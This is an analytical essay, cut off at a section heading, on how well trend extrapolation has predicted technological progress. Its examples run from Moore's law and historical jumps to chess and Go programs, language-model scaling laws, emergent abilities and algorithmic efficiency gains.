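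If progress is proportional to research effort, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a research staff the size of 1971's, working at the productivity of 2014, would have increased the number of transistors on a chip by only about 2% a year. So a forecaster who extended the trend in 1971 was also assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that companies would increase their research eighteenfold. Companies did so because each new generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next. From the 1990s chipmakers also published shared roadmaps that set out what each part of the industry had to achieve by which year, so the industry was partly working to meet the forecast.

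Popper's warning that trends last only as long as the conditions behind them applies here. Chips also used to become faster as transistors shrank, because smaller transistors needed less voltage and a given area of chip gave off no more heat. Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to continue this. Processor speeds, which had risen a hundredfold or more in twenty years, have since stayed at a few billion cycles a second, while the number of transistors has kept growing. Someone who extended both trends from 2000 would have been about right on transistor counts and far too high on speed, although the same companies were behind both.

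### The falling price of AI

The research group Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, science and games. The price of a given score fell unusually fast, by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

Their main example is a test of doctoral-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. This example is far from typical, since at the average rate the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

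According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year from 1940 to 2001, and the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year from 2001 to 2025. Epoch AI's researchers caution that these are market prices for fairly uniform products, whereas AI companies sell a changing mix of services.

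The detailed AI data cover only about three years. The price of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. A timing forecast therefore depends heavily on which rate is used. A task that costs an AI $100 would cost $1 after about 13 months at the initial rate, about 22 months at the average rate, and three years at the later rate.

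Estimates also depend on what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and it cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold for different tests and levels of performance. Prices can also fall because companies sell at a loss, and developers may train models specifically for the tests.

A reliable price curve can help predict when a score that AI has already reached will become cheap, but not when a model will first reach a higher one. To forecast higher scores, forecasters extend other trends, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete, or scaling laws, which link a model's errors to its size and training.

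### Sudden jumps

Trend forecasts fail badly when a quantity leaps far ahead of its past rate. For its study of 38 trends, AI Impacts asked for suggestions of famous leaps and collected the historical records.

They found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, 39 of which were worth a century or more. Many came from patchy records, where an apparent jump may only reflect missing data. The researchers judged by eye which ones clearly broke with the past, and only 14 of the century-sized jumps passed. Ten events caused them:

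| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
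| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic with a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | At least 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic with a military load | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

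New scientific knowledge was essential to two of these advances. Weight for weight, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, and the early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Before 1986, physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new material superconducted at more than 90.

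Other jumps came from technologies that people already had. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, flying about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles made a similar jump, because an unpowered warhead must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace concludes that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump, although someone who tracked only the transatlantic record would have been astonished.

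The dates of some jumps may have depended on very few people. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. The public lost confidence, and a lasting cable took another eight years. Cyrus Field, the businessman who led all five attempts, kept raising money and founding companies, and Grace thinks his persistence may have changed the date by years.

The size of a jump can also depend on which curve the researchers drew. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if the trend for all ships had the same shape, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead.

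Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump equal to a century of progress. The sample favours trends likely to contain jumps, and many of the records cover centuries, so this doesn't mean that a third of technologies will jump. Four of the ten events also come from closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. But the researchers examined some trends for only a short period, so they may have missed jumps outside it.

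Jumps were also more common in sizes, heights and other single features of products, which averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. An engineer can build an enormous ship that makes no money, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with the Great Eastern, but making something suddenly cheap is much harder. Only three of the trends measured something close to overall value for money, and none of those three had a jump.

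The rarity of large jumps helps reconcile them with the steady cost curves. Farmer and Lafond's records cover about a thousand years in total, counting each technology's years separately. At the rate AI Impacts found, about 0.1% per trend per year, those records would contain only about one jump equal to a century of progress.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. If a price falls by 10% a year, a jump worth a century would have to cut it by more than 99.99% at once. Explosives had improved so slowly that even doubling their power would have been worth centuries of progress.

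Jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record superconducting temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who assumes the old rate after a jump will therefore probably underestimate later progress, but has almost no data from which to estimate the new rate.

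## Chess and Go

Programmers spent decades trying to write chess and Go programs that could beat the best human player, and in both games they could measure how far they still had to go. By the late 1980s, people who extrapolated the ratings of chess programs were predicting the date of the win to within a few years. In Go, the developer of one of the strongest programs thought a win was about ten years away when it was only two.

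### Simon and Newell's ten years

In a November 1957 speech, published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints their reasons, which were that one program played a fair game of checkers, several others could play rudimentary chess, and research was moving fast.

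Simon and Newell had almost no record of playing strength to extrapolate from. The roboticist Hans Moravec later compiled one in *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), using the Elo scale, the standard system of chess ratings. He puts the best chess machine at about 800 points in 1956 and over 2700 in 1997, an average gain of some 46 points a year. To meet Simon and Newell's date, machines would have had to gain about 190 points a year.

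In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet two AI researchers £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. Chess programs gained almost no strength between 1968 and 1973, so a forecaster could easily have become too pessimistic about computer chess.

### How ratings followed computing speed

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. Each layer is one move by one player, called a ply. At the last layer the program scores every position, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces, and then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well.

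In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much searching deeper improved his chess program, Belle. He had it play matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper, and converted the scores into rating differences. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, each extra ply added about 200 points.

An extra ply costs about six times as much computation. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, but a program can skip branches that cannot affect its choice. Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold between 1956 and 1997, so Thompson's figure implies:

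extra plies = log(10,000,000) / log(6) ≈ 9

gain in rating = 9 × 200 = 1,800 points

The actual gain was about 1,900 points. The close match is partly luck. Thompson found in a later experiment with Joe Condon that the gains shrank beyond seven plies, while better software added points that the calculation leaves out.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1990 that a computer would be world champion by the end of the decade. As Kurzweil (1993) restated it, the program HiTech then had a rating of 2400 and the human champion 2800. HiTech had passed 2400 in 1988, so chess machines had gained about 1,600 points in 32 years:

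past gain = 1,600 / 32 = 50 points a year

time to close the gap = (2800 − 2400) / 50 = 8 years

Counting from 1990, that gives 1998. But HiTech was no longer the strongest machine. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, already had a rating of 2552, and starting from there in 1989 gives 1994. The choice of starting point moves the forecast by about four years, and the true date falls between the two.

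In 1986 Levy extended a graph of chess program ratings for 1967–1985 and also got 1994 as the year a computer would defeat the world champion, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), a newsgroup discussion that cites Levy's book. Three decades later, in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy remembered predicting 1997. He may have misremembered his forecast as more accurate than it was, which is a good reason to trust dated records over recollections.

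In 1989 Levy's judgement was much less accurate than his graph. At that year's computer chess championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave dates. The median was about 2000, and the average was 2005 among those who didn't answer "never". Levy answered 2014.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the leading program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he had changed his forecast to 2010–2020. He had spent years on one problem, how to evaluate an advanced pawn with no other pawns to protect it. He could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program couldn't. He was right about the program's weaknesses, but knowing them made his forecast worse, because a program with such weaknesses could still win by calculating further ahead.

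HiTech's creator, Hans Berliner, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which his programs played each other. In 1990 he and his colleagues wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would "not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". The same year, Feng-hsiung Hsu and the rest of the Deep Thought team projected that searching 14 or 15 plies would produce a rating of 3400.

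The team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, a supercomputer with special chess chips. It lost to world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Moravec charts its rating at 2700 to 2750, far below Hsu's projection but high enough to win the second match. Levy (1997) concluded that it belonged among the top four players in the world.

A six-game match is also a noisy test. Regan rated both players by comparing their moves with a stronger program's choices. By that measure, Deep Blue played at about 2915 in the 1996 match, which it lost, and about 2850 in the 1997 match, which it won, with a margin of about 200 points either way. Nobody could have used a rating curve to predict that Deep Blue would win in 1997 rather than 1996.

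### Why the chess method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess. According to *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), a player can have 250 or more options per turn in Go, compared with roughly 40 in chess.

Go's larger number of possible moves, about 250 per turn, would have slowed the chess method without ruling it out. With ideal skipping of branches, searching one ply deeper in Go takes about 16 times as much computation, because 16 is roughly the square root of 250. In Moravec's record, computing for chess doubled about every 21 months. At that pace, Go programs would gain a ply every seven years, while chess programs gained one every four and a half.

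The bigger obstacle was scoring the positions at the end of the search. All Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for a hundred moves. Levy pointed out that strong players often could not explain why one position was better than another, so programmers had no rule to copy. By 2004 Go programs had stalled, and faster computers hardly helped.

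In 1997, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Hut reasoned that an intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. Levy estimated that it would happen in about 2035.

Bettors did much better that year without any theory of Go. Finney (1997), in *Computers and games*, reported that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that implies about a 4% chance each year and a median date of 2014. Finney took the 60% to mean that nobody expected it soon.

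### Random games

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to choose moves without scoring positions. His program Crazy Stone tried a move, played random moves for both sides until the game ended, and recorded who had won. After thousands of games, it ranked a move that won 73% of the time above one that won 54%. The program then spent more of its random games on the promising moves and the likely replies to them. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and in its basic form it needs only the rules of the game.

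A forecaster in 1997 would have had to predict the breakthrough of Coulom's method, but by 2008 forecasters could measure how much the method gained from faster computers. That August the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim in a game that MoGo started with a handicap of nine stones already on the board.

In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn used the result to estimate when a computer could play a professional on even terms. With twice the computation, MoGo won 63% of its games against the original version, an advantage of about half a stone. One stone therefore needed four times the computation, or about four years of progress in computers. Kim thought that a game at eight stones would be hard, so reaching an even game would take about 32 years, until about 2040. Hearn knew that this ignored improvements in the method, but guessed that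 they would save only about a decade.

*Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012) relays a blogger's record of the Go program Zen, which rose from the first amateur master grade to the fifth between 2009 and 2012. It also reports that John Tromp, a strong amateur, bet in 1997 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Tromp won the bet at the end of 2010, and Zen beat him in January 2012.

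In March 2012 the Go program Zen beat a leading professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. The handicap programs needed to beat professionals had fallen by five stones in about three and a half years, and at that rate it would reach zero by early 2015. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in 2011 and also arrived at 2015.

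Then progress slowed. In March 2014 Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a professional, and Coulom guessed that winning without a handicap would take perhaps ten more years. Two years earlier Thompson, whose experiments had made progress in computer chess so predictable, had told a conference that he would put Go "way, way out".

But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

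### Learned judgement and AlphaGo

At the end of 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey found a way round the difficulty Levy had described. They trained a neural network on professional games to choose the next move, and it learned some of what strong players could not put into words. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead.

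Google DeepMind combined this approach with Coulom's. Its program AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves, another to estimate who was winning, and Monte Carlo tree search to explore the likely continuations. The networks learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil, though he won two of five faster informal games.

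When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had mastered checkers, told Scientific American that this was "not yet a Deep Blue moment". He recalled that chess machines had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016), so the same step took five months in Go.

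### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

The case for a break rests on AlphaGo's lead over rival programs. Even the single-machine version won 99.8% of its games against them, which corresponds to a lead of more than 1,000 Elo points. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's advance a "large, sudden jump in strength". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes AlphaGo's rise as quite distinct from that of chess machines.

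Brundage argued that computing power explains much of the jump. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics chip (GPU), and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and was about 800 points or more above the smallest. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people wrote most of its rivals. Yamashita's forecast was off by only a year, and Brundage thought that a forecaster who allowed for the extra money and staff might have seen no break in the trend.

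Other programs' results are hard to compare with AlphaGo's because the hardware differed. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* combines results from a November 2014 event played on two-core laptops with those from the Fan Hui match, in which AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

Both sides may be right, because they compare AlphaGo with different things. Going from 48 CPUs to 1,920 takes about five doublings, and going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight. At one doubling every 21 months, a small team with the same software would have waited nine to fourteen years to afford that much computing power. Coulom's forecast of ten years was therefore reasonable for a programmer on his budget.

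But computing power alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer than 48 CPUs, and AlphaGo used about 25 times as many against Fan Hui. By Hearn's rule, that is worth about 2.3 stones, but Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap in 2014. The rule probably overstates the gain, because it comes from a program playing against its earlier self. AlphaGo's networks must have supplied much of the remaining improvement, although nobody tested Crazy Stone on a cluster that large.

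Once DeepMind had the new method, extrapolation worked again. The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage took DeepMind's figures on how AlphaGo's rating rose with its hardware and extended them from two seconds a move to about five minutes. The extrapolated rating was roughly 3500, about Lee's level, and Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

### When a trend is enough

Extending a trend gave a good date for chess because the method behind the trend was good enough to reach the goal. Simon and Newell's forecast was far too early because nobody had yet built the fast searching machines that the goal required. Hut, Hearn and Coulom forecast dates for Go that were too late because they judged it by the methods of their day, and new ones arrived.

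The hard part of forecasting is knowing whether the current method is good enough. Berliner argued that faster search could not make up for missing knowledge, which was wrong for chess but right for Go until 2006. The difference was visible at the time, because chess programs gained about 200 rating points from each extra ply while Go programs gained almost nothing from faster computers. A forecaster in 2004 could have concluded from this that Go needed a new idea, but not that Coulom would have one within two years.

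## Language models: predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Chess was easy to forecast partly because Ken Thompson could measure how many rating points each extra ply of search added. Before training a language model, developers can similarly work out from the planned amount of computation how accurately it will predict text. But these forecasts have been a poor guide to when a model will write working programs or prove theorems, which most people care about more.

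### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.92 if p is 40% and 0.22 if p is 80%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of the computation, the amount of text and the model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For computation, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives

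L = (C₀ / C)^0.054

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 12%. Halving it takes about 375,000 times as much.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates the model's size N from the number of tokens D in its training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. A small model cannot absorb everything in a very large body of text, and a large model with too little text is undertrained. The DeepMind team concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion, so a developer with four times the computation should roughly double both. Critics later showed that the team had understated the uncertainty in this result. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification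 of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers 115 data points from the team's published graph and reaches the same conclusion about size and text.

These formulas are fitted to data, and nobody has derived them from a theory of how models learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local model because the slope can differ between kinds of training. Still, the pattern has held as models have grown about a millionfold.

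### Predicting GPT-4

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and their losses are 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, so each fall was 80% of the one before. If that continues, the next four tenfold increases will lower the loss by 0.256, 0.205, 0.164 and 0.131. The forecast for a run of 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times larger than the biggest test, is therefore

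2.28 − (0.256 + 0.205 + 0.164 + 0.131) ≈ 1.52

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.27, the same method would have given 1.43, so an error of 0.01 in one test run would have changed the forecast by about 0.09. Developers therefore use many test runs and train them all the same way.

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, its researchers fitted the curve

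L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where b is negative and c is the floor. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of its results, and tested it on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says that it could reliably predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

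The researchers also predicted GPT-4's ability to write code. Before training finished, they registered forecasts of its pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for all the groups except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

But they left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs an estimate of how often each small model solves a problem, and the researchers could not get one for problems that small models almost never solve. So they could predict improvement in an ability that small models already had to some degree, but not the appearance of a new one.

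### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In the 2022 paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that developers could predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. One of their examples was three-digit addition by versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

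The loss curve doesn't show such a change coming because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its probability for the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%, the loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.000046, which is too little to see on the graph.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases later that year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

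One case is a test called Word in Context, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether a word has the same meaning in both. Guessing scores 50%, and GPT-3 did no better. In 2020 its developers suggested that this might be because it reads text only from left to right, and they proposed trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat guessing with about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. Some chess programmers made a similar mistake in 1990, when they blamed missing knowledge for weaknesses that faster search later overcame.

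### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. On an arithmetic test, an answer with one wrong digit gets no marks, just like an answer with every digit wrong, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

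Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and the model passes only if it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task requires ten independent steps and all of them must be correct, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. The improvement in each step is modest, but on a graph the final score looks like it leaps suddenly.

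Small tests make this worse. If a question takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it should answer about one such question in a thousand correctly. On a test with 100 of these questions, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many characters it got wrong, and most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

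### Why a smooth measure is not enough

The reply weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning. But a forecaster can use a smooth measure only if they know in advance what to measure and what level of it matters.

Suppose the failure rate on each of the ten steps halves whenever computation grows tenfold, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%. A forecaster who has measured the first two rates can predict the other two, and so predict that the final score will rise to 60%. But if the real task has twenty steps, a 5% failure rate gives a final score of only 36%. And if users need the model to succeed 99% of the time on the ten-step task, each step must succeed 99.9% of the time, which would take nearly six more tenfold increases in computation. The same smooth curve can therefore lead to very different forecast dates, depending on how many steps the task has and how reliable the model must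 be.

The choice of scoring method also doesn't explain every jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that on some tasks performance begins to improve only when loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. The largest model it studied had 32 billion parameters, and the paper warns that past trends may not apply to larger models.

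Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It chooses correctly if the most likely wrong answer has 35%, and incorrectly if that answer has 45%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so even an exact forecast of the loss doesn't determine the score.

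Larger models do worse on some tasks, and a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected examples. In one, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its result. The downward trend would have suggested that GPT-4 would do badly on this task, but it did well.

OpenAI later published the losses at which some abilities had appeared. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that loss is the best single measure of progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the thresholds he gave. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, models gained what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

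Pachocki stressed that none of this was obvious beforehand. He expects more such abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI did predict GPT-4's pass rate on most of a programming test. But it is fair about the abilities that matter most here. Nobody had measured small models' success rate at solving famous open problems, because they had never solved one.

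In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that overall performance improves steadily while particular abilities can emerge unpredictably. They say that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and can't yet tell whether better methods will make them forecastable. One of their examples is that models became much better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models rather than a larger training run, so no curve of loss against computation could have shown it.

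### Training after the loss is set

Developers measure loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or a working program. The loss does not reflect this later stage, which developers have relied on much more heavily since 2024.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released in December 2026, shows how much loss and ability can diverge. Anthropic scored models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

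| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

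Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were consistent with the scaling laws. A forecaster could have predicted the model's loss correctly and still not foreseen that few people would want to pay for it.

Capabilities have not improved at the same pace as loss either. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Yet OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

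### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

The scaling law relates loss to computation only for models trained in the same way. A better training method reaches the same loss with less computation, so the old curve no longer applies.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. During training, a program called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, partly on the basis of recent adjustments. The paper's optimiser takes account of a longer stretch of past adjustments as training goes on. The usual optimiser would need up to 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss. In tests on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the new optimiser's advantage persisted or grew with size.

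Some improvements hardly help in small runs, which makes their effect on large runs hard to forecast. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A new design might save only 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer who tested it only at the smaller size might reject it.

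Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and are now senior figures at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders usually overestimate how much computation goes into the company's Claude models. Most of the models it released that year, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That many operations would be enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, following the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

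Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a model's total training computation is a much worse guide to its abilities than its loss. He added that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. Computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning.

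Forecasts that rely on computation alone have a serious problem, because they leave out improvements in algorithms. Bengio and colleagues say that the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. They also say that algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, though the data are consistent with anything from two to six times. Suppose a milestone would need a thousand times more computation with today's methods. Growth in computation alone would reach it in 4.3 years. Adding algorithmic progress shortens that to 3 years at the low estimate and 2 at the high one.

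If the largest training runs stop growing, the gap is much wider. Someone who counts only computation would then predict the milestone will never come, but with algorithms improving threefold a year, it would come in about 6 years.

Laws that rely on computation have the same weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it. Anthropic has been asking legislators since June to lower it to 10²⁵. At threefold progress a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in about two years.

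Loss avoids part of this problem, because a better algorithm lowers it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But forecasters would still have to predict the loss itself. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed more than six years to get from o3's loss to that of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it released the two models about 19 months apart.

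OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly to AI's help with the work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs much larger, and that when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research and spare computation arrived all at once. If that is right, the sharp bend in 2026 was partly a delayed continuation of the old trend, and forecasters should not expect the new rate to last. The published curve is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

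Outsiders can estimate how much computation a company has from its chips and data centres, but they have no comparable way to observe its algorithms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Employees of the large AI companies can therefore make forecasts that nobody else can check.

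Forecasters without that access can extrapolate from release dates instead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares predictions of benchmark scores from training computation with predictions from a model's release date. A trend over time reflects everything that changed, including better algorithms, even secret ones. Extending the trend means assuming that algorithms will keep improving at the same pace. A forecaster who had extended the trend in Epoch AI's index from the two years before April 2024 would have expected only about half the progress of the next two years.

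## Forecasts of AI milestones that have come due

For decades, people have forecast when AI would gain particular abilities, and since 2021 some have done so in contests with prizes and scores. Many of these forecasts have now come due. For tasks that an AI can do on a computer, most of the predicted dates were too late, a few by ten years or more. For robots, cars and jobs, the predicted dates were more often too early.

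### Steinhardt's contest

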